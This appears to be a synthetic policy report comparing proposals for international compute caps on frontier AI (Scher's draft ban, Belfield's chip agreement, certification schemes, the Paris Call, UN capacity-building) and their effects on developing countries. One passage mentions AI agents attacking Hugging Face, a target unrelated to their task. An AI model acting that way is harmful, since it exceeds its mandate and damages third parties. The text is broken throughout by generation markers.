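The draft limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. It bans training above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller training runs unrestricted. The ceiling is below what today's frontier models use, and even below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Scher and colleagues set it low on purpose because methods improve every year, so the same amount of computing produces more capable models.

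Most of the duties also fall on members with no frontier developer.

| Article | What such a member must do or accept |
|---|---|
| I | Ban work towards superintelligence at home, and not obstruct other members' reasonable efforts to prevent it elsewhere |
| III | Accept the authority of an Executive Council that begins with only the United States and China, each holding a veto over the technical body that runs the system |
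| IV | Report any training run above 10²² operations in advance, with its code and data, and wait for American and Chinese inspectors on site to approve it |
| V | Within 120 days, register every cluster of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent and house it at a declared site |
| VI | Let the technical body track all chip sales, which normally go through between members; sales of chip-making equipment need the Council's consent |
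| VII | Admit continuous monitoring, and switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify |
| VIII–IX | Ban research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and police the ban |
| X | Open a suspected site within 24 hours of a Council request, up to 20 times a year |
| XI | Explain itself within five days if another member raises a concern |
| XII | Tolerate sabotage or military strikes by other members, as a last resort, against projects aimed at superintelligence |
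| XIII | Let the technical body test models from declared training runs |
| XIV | Accept amendments that the Council adopts, though it may suggest its own and attend a review conference every three years |
| XV | Give 12 months' notice before leaving, and hand over or disable its large chip clusters |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect universities but not hobbyists. The Brazilian university that wants 64 H100s for Portuguese medical records now needs an American licence, whereas under the draft a sale between members would have a presumption of approval. But the university would have to declare its chips, and might have to move them to a larger monitored centre and use them remotely.

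Training would be harder. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s reach the approval line of 10²² operations in about a week and the ceiling of 10²⁴ in two years. At the same rate, 64 chips would reach the first in under two days and the second in six months. An inspector from either Washington or Beijing could refuse the run, and the technical body's staff would have supervised access to the patient records. The body could exempt medical projects, but either government could veto the exemption.

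The draft sets a lower cap of 10²³ operations on adapting an existing model, the cheapest route for most countries. The university's chips would reach that cap in about 18 days. Running existing models has no such cap, so a health ministry could keep using its X-ray software and a school system could keep using its chatbot. The draft also encourages research on specific applications, such as diagnostics.

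The room for everyday use of AI may already be shrinking. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that running existing models would do little to advance AI research. They warned that once running a model could advance it significantly, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Amodei's account of AI speeding up its own development suggests that this point is near or has passed. If so, an effective agreement would have to intrude much further on ordinary data centres than the draft does, including those in countries that have never trained a large model.

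The research ban is also awkward because it forbids methods that cut the computing needed for training, which would most help countries with few chips. The draft forbids these methods because they would also let a secret project work with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, and that consumer computers could eventually become dangerous if this continued.

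Countries that stayed outside would lose much more. Members would by default refuse to sell them AI chips or chip-making equipment, and would need the technical body's permission to sell them other modern chips, including the processors in phones and laptops. Non-members could still rent computing power from monitored data centres abroad, but the commentary discusses cutting that off as well. Article XII would apply to them even without their agreement.

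In return, a member could own and run AI chips under supervision. It would pay nothing toward the regular budget, which the Council's members fund, and it would gain the same protection from an uncontrolled superintelligence as everyone else. If the danger is as great as Scher and colleagues believe, that protection matters more than the other benefits. But a country that doubted the danger would mostly gain permission to keep buying chips it can already buy.

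No article in the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues obliges rich members to supply chips, finance or models. Members could use models trained by others only if the owners allowed it. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and AI infrastructure as inducements, and mention pooled resources at an early stage, but leave these out of the binding text. People who favour trading chips for safety commitments would write that exchange explicitly into the agreement.

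### Who could end the limits, and when

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues has no end date. They suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a several-year record of solving alignment problems, the difficulties of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Strong controls on misuse and a jointly monitored global AI project might be further conditions. The agreement's articles include none of these conditions. Instead, the limits would rise when the technical body proposed raising them and neither the United States nor China objected, so either government could keep them in force for the whole world.

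*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews arms control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement. None of these treaties specifies an achievement that would end it, and most set out only how a dissatisfied member may leave.

Finke compares several ways to decide when a cap on training compute should rise. A fixed date is easy to check, but developers would prepare for it and might be ready to race the day the cap ended. A long period without AI accidents would prove little about what would happen without the cap, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident. A panel of experts could judge the risk more accurately, but governments might not accept its verdict. If the cap lasted until a joint global project existed, a country whose participation was essential could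 keep the cap in place by staying out.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and upheaval in society. Member states would then need to approve these conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the limits would stay in place if states disagreed. Finke's plan would do much more to reassure a country that fears permanent restrictions, but it is also more likely to lapse while the danger remains.

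Members could also leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose four months by imagining that an outsider had obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit. Members would need to be free of the limit in time to stay ahead, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. In Finke's scenario, only China and the members of NATO sign at first, with pressure on others to follow, so no country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia would be among the first to sign. If one of these countries caught up, the members could treat its success as a reason to abandon restraint.

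### Would limits freeze today's hierarchy?

Many people in developing countries already object to how a few states and companies dominate AI. In July 2026 two coalitions of civil society groups from the global South issued a joint statement to a UN meeting on AI governance. According to CADE (2026), a civil society project, they blamed AI development for entrenching "neocolonial structures" and said a handful of American and Chinese corporations control over 90 percent of the world's AI data-centre capacity. Lean (2026) reported in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* that they wanted a "South-led AI paradigm". The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, insisted in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that a few large economies cannot decide the rules alone.

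These groups were criticising the present order two months before Amodei's essay, and they did not reject limits as such. But limits controlled by Washington and Beijing could make that order permanent. Chinese state media made a similar accusation against the United States alone. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the *Global Times* calling the proposed slowdown an attempt to preserve American hegemony and shut China out of AI governance.

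Supporters of limits reply that an unlimited race would be worse for poorer countries. If AI now speeds up AI research, the leaders' advantage is likely to grow, and countries such as Malawi have no say in how fast the leaders go. The agents that attacked Hugging Face chose a target unrelated to their task, so a country cannot keep itself safe by staying out of the race. Few low-income countries have a specialist team to respond to a similar attack.

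The reply is persuasive about technical ability. A ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would stop American and Chinese companies from training models at their current scale, while most countries have never trained a model near that size and would have room to catch up. The gap between the best models and those a middle-income country could build or download would probably narrow.

The objection about control is stronger. The draft would turn American influence over chip makers into a legal right to deny a country chips, share that right with China, and add a veto over large training runs everywhere. A member that disliked the arrangement could leave only by giving up its large clusters.

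Scher and colleagues argue that the Council should be small so that it can respond faster. But their draft already lets the head of the technical body tighten the most important limits for 30 days without waiting for anyone. Decisions about raising the ceiling, sharing chips or ending the agreement could take months, which leaves time for countries such as Kenya and Brazil to vote on them.

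## The case for access in return for safety commitments

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft ban would require Kenya or Brazil to register their chips and admit inspectors, but it would not require anyone to sell them chips. Supporters of conditional access want one agreement to require both safeguards and access. A state would get chips, models or export markets if it accepted safeguards, such as tracking its AI chips and letting outsiders test any frontier models its companies build, and would get none of these if it refused.

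The exchange lets suppliers sell widely without losing track of what they have sold. It also gives poorer countries a reason to join, however dangerous their governments think AI is. A finance minister who doubts that superintelligence will ever exist can still see the use of a national data centre. Published conditions that applied to every country would also improve on the American licences of November 2026, under which a Brazilian university's order can fail because of how Washington rates Brazil.

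### What rich states could share, and why they might

*Benefit sharing* means efforts to widen and speed up other countries' access to the economic and social benefits of AI. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) describe three motives for it in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

One motive is economic growth. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and AI could raise output and improve clinics and schools. It could also hurt poorer economies that compete through cheap labour, if machines can do the same work for less. A government that mainly wants growth needs money and useful applications, and may not mind who owns the underlying model.

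Another motive is technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs and without undue outside control. This is a reason to host chips within the country and train local staff.

The last is geopolitics. A leading state may share AI to win customers, allies or support for its export controls. It may also offer access in return for signing a safety agreement. Many countries would gain if everyone kept common safety standards, but each is tempted to ignore them to help its own AI industry. The prospect of losing access would weaken that temptation. Dennis and colleagues add that a country that believes a promise to share the gains from frontier AI has less reason to gamble on building a frontier model of its own.

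The motives conflict once access comes with specific conditions. A supplier might forbid recipients to build competing models, or require them to use its cloud service. Such terms might not harm growth, but they would defeat the purpose of access for a country that wants self-determination.

The benefits themselves also fall into three groups, and each has drawbacks.

Sharing *resources* means sharing compute, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. Governments could build a common pool of compute, much as European states share the physics laboratory CERN, or pay for developers in poorer countries to rent compute. Sharing resources does the most for self-determination, but it is expensive and puts the means to build harmful systems in more hands. The resources are also of little use without each other. Chips need engineers, and in 2022 reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers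 trained in India stayed there. Dennis and colleagues add that moving chips away from the leading developers could slow frontier progress, which they count as a drawback but people who want slower progress would count as a benefit.

Sharing *systems* means giving people cheaper use of finished models or publishing the weights, so recipients avoid the cost of development. But even modest prices can be too high. In January 2025, ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in a low-income country. Companies could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix does, though customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the discount. Lower prices also don't help people without internet access.

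Sharing money lets recipients choose how to spend it, and they may need roads more than AI. It also doesn't directly spread dangerous capabilities. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Governments could also tax AI profits to pay for aid, or set up a fund that owned shares in AI companies and distributed the dividends. But it is hard to get companies and governments to pay. Only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023.

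Offering benefits in return for safety commitments works only if the supplier can later withhold those benefits. Nobody can take back published weights, so open models make a poor bargaining tool, however useful they are. Rented compute and paid access to a model work much better, because the provider can cut them off at once. Dennis and colleagues list this flexibility as an advantage of sharing compute through the cloud, but a government seeking self-determination would see it as the main reason not to rely on the cloud.

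The offer also has to be something the country could not easily get anyway. Prices for a given level of AI ability have fallen so fast that access to last year's models is a weak inducement. Dennis and colleagues recommend funding internet connections and narrow applications for health or farming immediately, since these carry little risk. There is no strong safety reason to attach conditions to them. That leaves large quantities of advanced chips and the most capable models as the things worth bargaining over.

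### Chips for states that pass inspection

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes two linked institutions modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). An International AI Agency would write safety standards for frontier AI, check that states were applying them, and promote research and access. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, participating countries would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that did not comply with the agency's standards.

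Each member would first require its developers to notify the government before a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, assess the risks, protect the model's weights from theft and submit the model to independent tests. Belfield expects these rules to affect only five to ten very large companies worldwide. A country with no such company would mostly need to enact the law, keep a record of where its chips were and provide evidence that nobody was passing them on.

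The checks would grow in four phases:

- Every advanced chip gets a unique identity and an entry in a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
- Sellers keep a chain of custody, so that the last recorded holder answers for a missing chip, and auditors make random checks.
- New chips carry security features. Some could confirm their location, and others could stop working unless they regularly received a signed electronic certificate.
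- Exporters withhold large quantities of chips from states outside the agency.

The penalty would work because AI chips become outdated quickly. An expelled state would keep the chips it had, but it could not buy the next generation and would soon fall behind. It could buy again once it complied.

A few governments could enforce the plan, since the companies that matter are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. That makes it practical, but it also means these governments could impose it without any developing country's consent. Belfield acknowledges that critics could call the arrangement unfair and arrogant, and thinks the agency is more likely to consist of American allies than to include China. An agreement without China would last only while Chinese factories could not supply the states it excluded. In 2024, Belfield thought a competitive Chinese supply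 chain was years, if not decades, away.

The plan covers withholding chips in much more detail than supplying them. A compliant state would be allowed to buy chips, but no one would have to sell it any, and the agency's work on skills and infrastructure has no budget. Belfield mentions French proposals for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" solidarity mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. The deal would have to include something like these for permission to buy chips to be of much use to a country that could not afford them.

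### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that each government inspect companies itself, while an International AI Organization certifies that the government's oversight meets international standards. The plan is modelled on how international bodies oversee civil aviation, shipping and national defences against money laundering. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short account of the plan, argues that national rules are not enough because harms from AI cross borders and its supply chains span many countries.

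Trade restrictions would enforce the plan. States could ban imports of goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and jointly restrict exports of specialised hardware to those countries. Certification might require a state to impose both restrictions, in which case each new member would make it more costly to stay out.

This would suit a government that did not want foreign inspectors in its data centres, because its own officials would inspect them. But those officials would need to be competent, and many poorer states have few people who can test an AI system. A careful company would suffer if its country's regulator were weak.

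The import ban also covers much more than chips. Read literally, it could apply to clothing from a Bangladeshi manufacturer that planned its production with a model from an uncertified country. The firm might lose its European customers even if it had never owned an AI chip. For a country that exports a lot but uses little computing power, losing those markets would be far worse than losing the right to buy chips.

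### A treaty with conditions for developers

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional AI safety treaty. The condition applies to development, so a company could keep building a model as long as auditors found the risk acceptable.

The treaty would include a compute threshold, set by government AI safety institutes. The institutes would test models above the threshold during training, with access to at least part of the models' inner workings. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the government responsible would have to make sure development stopped. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. Cloud companies would report how much compute their customers used, and governments would monitor chip sales and allow inspections. Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty would be effective only if both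 the United States and China took part.

The treaty's provisions contain no promise of access. Scholefield and colleagues discuss benefit sharing and trade as incentives, and consider them more promising than a joint research project. They cite research that found treaties more effective when they covered trade or finance and included a means of enforcement. But they exclude global inequality from the scope of their paper, so someone else would have to draft the terms of access, which matter most to countries such as Kenya and Indonesia.

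Still, this treaty puts its heaviest duties on the companies and countries that are racing, which a chip agreement among American allies might not do. A supplier can refuse chips to Indonesia, but it is hard to see who would refuse them to the United States if American companies broke the rules. In theory Taiwan or the Netherlands could, but Belfield points out, in another context, that East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence.

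Both designs also depend on tests that may be inconclusive. Scholefield and colleagues note that the British government's AI safety institute has said current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Auditors would therefore have to judge what risk was acceptable, and a government that wanted to punish a rival could try to influence their judgement.

### Altman's forum and the Paris Call

In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, and the company took them offline on 12 June. The dispute overshadowed the AI discussion a few days later at the G7 summit of rich democracies in Evian, France. Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman used the summit to call for an "international forum" that would set globally accepted testing standards, provide impartial analysis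 of capabilities and risks, and help countries cooperate.

Altman's proposal covers safety commitments but, as reported, offers no chips or models to those who join and sets no penalty for those who stay out. It is also unclear who would take part. Altman told the G7 leaders that "the citizens of the free world make the rules", which could leave out many of the countries that want access.

The G7 leaders discussed something closer to an exchange. Under a "trusted partners" scheme, selected countries or companies outside the United States could use advanced American models, partly to strengthen their cyber defences, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Unless the scheme had published criteria, Washington could decide who qualified as it saw fit. France might qualify easily, but Ghana would first have to find out what Washington required.

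On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France convened about fifty participants in person and by video. The meeting ended with a joint declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the French presidency, which refers to AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". Heads of state or government from Canada, Japan, Britain, Bahrain and other countries took part, as did the US Treasury secretary. Sierra Leone, one of the world's poorest countries, also took part.

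ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that developers of advanced models promised to disclose known capabilities and risks, give access to qualified independent evaluators and build in ways to shut their systems down. Governments, developers and researchers agreed to create a common evaluation framework and put non-sensitive results in a public repository. Governments also promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders, which could eventually help victims in poorer countries.

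OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed the Paris Call. The French safety group CeSIA objected that it lacked enforcement power, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or system of sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

A stronger Call could tie market access to its commitments, so that governments admitted only the products of companies that kept them. The reported commitments contain no such link. Macron did argue from the buyers' side in June, when he warned that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. The European Union already keeps AI systems that break its AI Act out of its market.

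Developing countries could reverse the usual bargain by granting AI companies access to their markets in return for safety commitments. They would have more bargaining power than they do when asking for chips, because so many users live there. They would need to act together, because a company could do without any one of the smaller markets.

### The designs compared

| Design | Offer | Demand | Who checks | After a breach |
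|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement and International AI Agency (Belfield) | Permission to buy large quantities of the best chips; some help with skills and infrastructure | Rules for frontier developers; tracking of chips | The agency, at first through documents and remote monitoring, later through inspections | Exporters withhold large quantities of chips until the state complies |
| Certification of countries (Trager and colleagues) | Normal trade with certified states in chips and in goods made with AI | National oversight that meets international standards; possibly trade limits on uncertified states | The International AI Organization checks states, and states check companies | Other states may ban imports and restrict hardware exports |
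| Conditional safety treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Nothing binding; benefit sharing and trade as possible incentives | Audits of models, security and management above a compute threshold | AI safety institutes and accredited private auditors | The state must pause the model; the provisions set no trade or chip penalty |
| Altman's forum (Broadband Breakfast) | Shared standards and expert analysis | Cooperation on testing | Impartial experts | None proposed |
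| Paris Call (ABC Color) | Public test results and earlier warning of serious incidents | Disclosure, independent evaluation and a means of shutting systems down | Independent evaluators | No sanctions regime |

Only the chip agreement and the certification plan contain both an offer and a penalty. Researchers drew up both, and no government has adopted either.

### Five thousand accelerators for Indonesia

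Suppose Indonesia's government wants 5,000 H100s to run software for hospitals, schools and tax offices, and to train a model in the country's languages. At 2025 prices the chips would cost roughly $160 million, and the data centre would draw about seven megawatts. The sale would need an American licence under the November rule because Indonesia is one of the five listed destinations.

Under the Secure Chips Agreement, officials would first have to decide whether 5,000 chips counted as a large quantity. Belfield gives no figure but says that small-scale compute should mostly be exempt. The paper is mainly about frontier clusters, which Belfield expects could hold tens of millions of H100-equivalents by 2030, and Indonesia's order is tiny by that standard. If the exporters instead used the American limit for data centres, about 750 H100s, the order would be more than six times the limit and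 would not be exempt.

If the agreement did apply, Indonesia would join the agency, pass a law on frontier models and enter each chip in the registry. Once the agency found the country compliant, Nvidia could ship the order. Hospital software would need no further approval, and the language model probably would not either. Even if all 5,000 chips ran at full speed on nothing else, they would take nearly eight months to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a developer must notify its government.

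The price would still be a problem. From January 2020 to September 2023, before the American AI Exports Program existed, the US Export-Import Bank approved nearly $8 million to help countries buy American AI, according to Dennis and colleagues. That is about a twentieth of the cost of this order.

If 1,000 of the chips disappeared and some turned up in China, the registry would show which contractor last held them. If the agency found that Indonesia had failed to control them, the exporters would stop large shipments. The remaining 4,000 chips would keep serving the hospitals, but if they needed regular certificates to run, the issuer could switch them off.

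Under the certification plan, Indonesia would qualify or not as a country, and nobody would examine the individual chip order. An Indonesian regulator would supervise the data centre. According to Scholefield and colleagues' review, Trager and colleagues suggest licences for training above 10²⁴ operations. The 5,000 chips could reach that in under two and a half days, so the language model might well need a licence. An Indonesian official would decide whether to grant it, but under standards approved by an international body. Some other treaty proposals in the review would regulate training from as little as 10²¹ operations, which this cluster would pass in under four minutes.

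Indonesia would risk losing more under certification than under the chip agreement. If the regulator failed to stop an unrelated private company from breaking the rules, the country could lose its certificate, and with it the hospitals' next order and some of its exports. Membership might also require Indonesia to limit trade in AI products with uncertified states, which could include China, its largest trading partner. A government that only wanted the chips would probably prefer the chip agreement, despite the foreign auditors.

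For Indonesia, either plan could replace a discretionary American licence with known rules. Colombia, another middle-income country, is not on the American list. Under the November rule, it can buy the same 5,000 chips without a licence, so long as the data centre does not supply too much compute to companies from China and the other embargoed countries. Either plan could therefore add conditions to a purchase Colombia can already make.

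### When a condition becomes a threat

Colombia's position fits one of the ways Dennis and colleagues say benefit sharing could become coercive. In this scenario, a leading state restricts a technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary trade, then offers to relax the restriction in return for an agreement that mainly protects its own lead.

A country could also face coercion after accepting fair terms. Once its clinics and tax offices rely on a foreign model, the government that controls access could threaten to end it unless the country changes its vote at the UN or its telecoms supplier. The order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed how fast a government can cut off foreign users, including those in allied countries, without accusing them of breaking any agreement. Even sincere safety conditions can entrench the power of the states that set them, a complaint many countries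 have long made about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Supporters have four main replies. One is that supply could be guaranteed. Dennis and colleagues say that benefit sharing will probably need commitment and accountability mechanisms, though they don't settle on particular ones. A contract could fix quantities and prices, require a year's notice before any cut, and make the supplier pay if it stopped deliveries without a proven breach. Owning the chips would help more, since a machine in Jakarta would keep running if an American company closed its owner's cloud account. But the certificates that Belfield describes would remove much of this protection. Belfield also describes chips that start a frontier training run only when several parties approve it. The same technique might require several parties to agree before anyone could switch off a hospital's computers. However, no contract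 fully protects a buyer against a government that invokes national security. Anthropic, for example, had to obey the June order even though it thought the order unwarranted.

Another reply is that recipients should have several suppliers, so that none can coerce them. But this would also weaken enforcement, because exporters can punish a state for breaking its safety commitments only if it cannot buy elsewhere. If Indonesia could replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's within a month, neither American threats nor the agency's sanctions would have much force. An agreement that bound every major supplier to the same grounds for refusing to sell would avoid this problem, but it would have to include China.

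Supporters also propose a neutral agency to decide who has complied. This would be clearly better than having a single government act as seller, judge and rival. It would protect Indonesia much better if a finding of compliance obliged exporters to license the sale, which Belfield's plan does not require. The agency's neutrality would depend on who funded and staffed it, and an agency made up only of American allies would struggle to convince countries that buy from both sides.

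The remaining reply is to give recipients a vote. Dennis and colleagues call this "sharing governance" and treat it as a benefit in its own right. They want low- and middle-income countries represented when governments design the arrangements, because suppliers working alone are likely to misjudge what others need. However, recipients would outnumber suppliers and might vote to weaken the safeguards. To limit this risk, recipients could vote on the rules while inspectors decide individual cases, so that a country accused of losing chips did not judge itself. Suppliers might also insist that any change win a majority in both groups. That would make it harder for either side to abuse the system, but it would slow down revisions, and some researchers in Scholefield and colleagues' review think compute thresholds may need revising every couple of months.

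## The case for access first, through the UN, BRICS and China

Under the plans for conditional access, Ghana would get large quantities of advanced chips only after the leading states had agreed on terms and inspectors had confirmed that it was complying. People who put access first object to this wait because Ghana did not start the AI race, and its hospitals and schools could use the technology even if the United States and China never trust each other. Most of what they need is also much less advanced than frontier AI, so withholding it would do little to slow the leading states.

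António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, is the best-known advocate of putting access first. In New Delhi in February 2026, he said that AI's future must not be "left to the whims of a few billionaires" and that without investment many countries would be "logged out of the AI age", according to Anews' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026). The BRICS governments and China also want wider access, though advocates in China blame export controls more.

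People who mainly fear a catastrophe may not be persuaded by arguments about fairness, so supporters also make the practical argument that a country can't manage the risks of AI without its own trained people and computers.

### Who deals with the damage

When attackers use AI to break into a country's tax or hospital systems, an incident response team has to find the breach, close it and restore the service. High-income countries have 500 such teams and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures cited by the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). The count may have missed some teams, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

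Most plans for international limits on AI include shared reports of serious incidents, but a state gains little from reports it can't act on. Suppose an American laboratory learns that criminals are using its model to hack tax offices and warns other governments. A country's response team would read the warning that night and check whether anyone had already broken in, but if the country has no such team, the warning may sit in a ministry's inbox.

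Testing also needs local people. The Gates Foundation found that leading speech-recognition systems had error rates below 6 percent in English and above 60 percent in Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria, according to Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* (2026). A telephone health line built on such a system could pass every test in California and still be dangerous in Ibadan. In an interview with Goldberg, *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Gill said that the risks arise at the frontier and also wherever people deploy AI without safeguards or an understanding of the local context.

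This argument is strong on accidents and crime, but much weaker on loss of control of a superintelligence, the danger that worries supporters of a moratorium. A response team in Malawi could restore a tax system, but it could not stop an American or Chinese company from losing control of a superintelligence.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. It approved the 40 members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the South Centre (2026). They serve for three years in a personal capacity. Eight come from African countries, while the United States and China have two each. The co-chairs are Maria Ressa, who also announced the call for AI red lines, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

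The panel reviews research and reports where scientists agree and disagree, much as the UN's climate panel does. It has no power to inspect companies or set rules, and its mandate keeps it from recommending particular policies.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel's first assessment, came out in July. The panel cited estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15 percent, leaving 10 percent for all other countries. It also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The panel concluded that buying access to AI tools does not by itself bring equal benefits, because countries also need data, skills and institutions to use them.

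These findings support the case for building capacity, but the panel also gave some support to people who want limits. It warned that developers lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments want evidence before they act but may get it only when it is too late. The UN's version of access first does not mean postponing safety. At the launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait" when discussing the need for shared rules, according to UN News (2026).

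One of the panel's shorter briefs, on capacity-building, was released on 22 November and recommended that countries test AI systems in their own languages to find where they fail or are unsafe. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, a panel member, explained that models do far worse in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, but that more than 1,000 languages already have the foundations for catching up.

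Governments discussed the first report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to Guterres, 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion of AI. A similar number, 118, had joined none of the main governance initiatives in 2024, so the Dialogue seems to have reached many of the governments that those initiatives had left out.

The UN dialogue could do little more than reach them. Nobody was negotiating a treaty, and a government and an outside expert or organisation jointly chaired each themed discussion. Finlay (2026) argued afterwards, in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, that a roadmap for dealing with the risks already exists. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

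A network of centres of excellence does the practical work. These are universities and institutes that train people and share expertise across borders. Kenya and Saudi Arabia launched the idea with a joint call at the General Assembly. Early on, 14 countries had nominated institutions, including Ethiopia, Guinea, Rwanda, Senegal, China and India, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. By November 2026 the network had 27 centres in five regions, the Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reported. The network has grown quickly, but a centre can be anything from a well-equipped laboratory to little more than an office. A better measure would be how many medical or farming tools the centres had tested for governments that could not test them alone.

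### Bridgetown and shared pools of chips

On 23 November 2026 Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Barbados builds no frontier models, and Gill said that the countries most exposed to global problems should help shape the responses. Mottley wanted buyers of AI to be able to switch it off, a demand about national control.

Guterres asked governments to draw up a common framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The allAfrica report *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) said he wanted shared approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help so that every country could apply the safeguards. Governments would also tell one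 another about serious incidents and near misses. Gill had said beforehand that the framework would not be a treaty or regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety institutions.

Such a framework could still be useful. For example, a Ghanaian regulator could interpret the results of a Kenyan test of a diagnostic tool instead of repeating the work. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so someone else will be responsible for meeting the deadline.

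The hosts also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies set up regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), so that every country could reach a basic level of computing power.

In a regional pool, several countries would share one data centre, and their researchers would book time on it over the internet. A pool can keep its machines busier than a single university could, and countries buying together can bargain for lower prices. But connections to a centre in another country may be slow, and some countries' laws require certain data to stay in the country, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI*. Delay matters little when training a model overnight, so a pool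 suits research better than daily public services such as a telephone line that has to answer at once.

The American rule of November 2026 would also affect where governments put a pool. A South-East Asian pool in Malaysia would need a licence for its advanced chips unless an American company owned it, while one in the Philippines generally would not. The supplier of a pool in Nairobi would need permission if companies from Somalia and other embargoed countries together used more than about 750 H100s.

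Africa's current demand for compute is small. Shikha Gitau, who has built an index of that demand, put it at 2.5 million GPU-hours a year, of which the continent can get only 5 percent. One GPU running all year provides 8,760 hours, so about 285 GPUs running nonstop would meet the whole demand, or about 570 if they were idle half the time.

The shortage is harder to measure. GeekWire's *UN digital envoy warns AI influence is concentrated* reported that researchers and developers in Africa have fewer than 1,000 GPUs for training models on local languages. Yet even 500 GPUs running constantly would supply more than the 2.5 million hours. Either the two figures count different things, or many existing GPUs are old, idle or closed to most of the people who need them. The need would also grow once researchers could get computing time, since few plan projects for computers they don't expect to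 be able to use.

### What three billion dollars would buy

A proposed Global Fund for AI would pay for this. Guterres set out the idea in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which groups countries into five tiers of AI maturity. Countries in the lowest tier have little expertise, unstable electricity and usually no national AI strategy. The fund would help a group of them reach the next tier within two to four years by paying for a "minimum irreducible" capacity, meaning enough skills, compute, data and models to adapt AI to local needs and test it safely.

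Guterres proposed starting the fund with $1 billion to $3 billion, and in New Delhi he settled on a target of $3 billion. The five largest US technology spenders plan to invest that much about every day and a half in 2026.

This is a rough budget of what the money could buy. Each chip needs around 1.4 kilowatts, including servers and cooling. All the prices below except the chip's are assumptions, and they vary a lot between countries.

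| Cost of one H100 over four years | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | $31,250 | Scher and colleagues' 2025 price |
| Share of the building | $14,000 | $10 million per megawatt |
| Electricity | $7,400 | 15 US cents per kilowatt-hour, running constantly |
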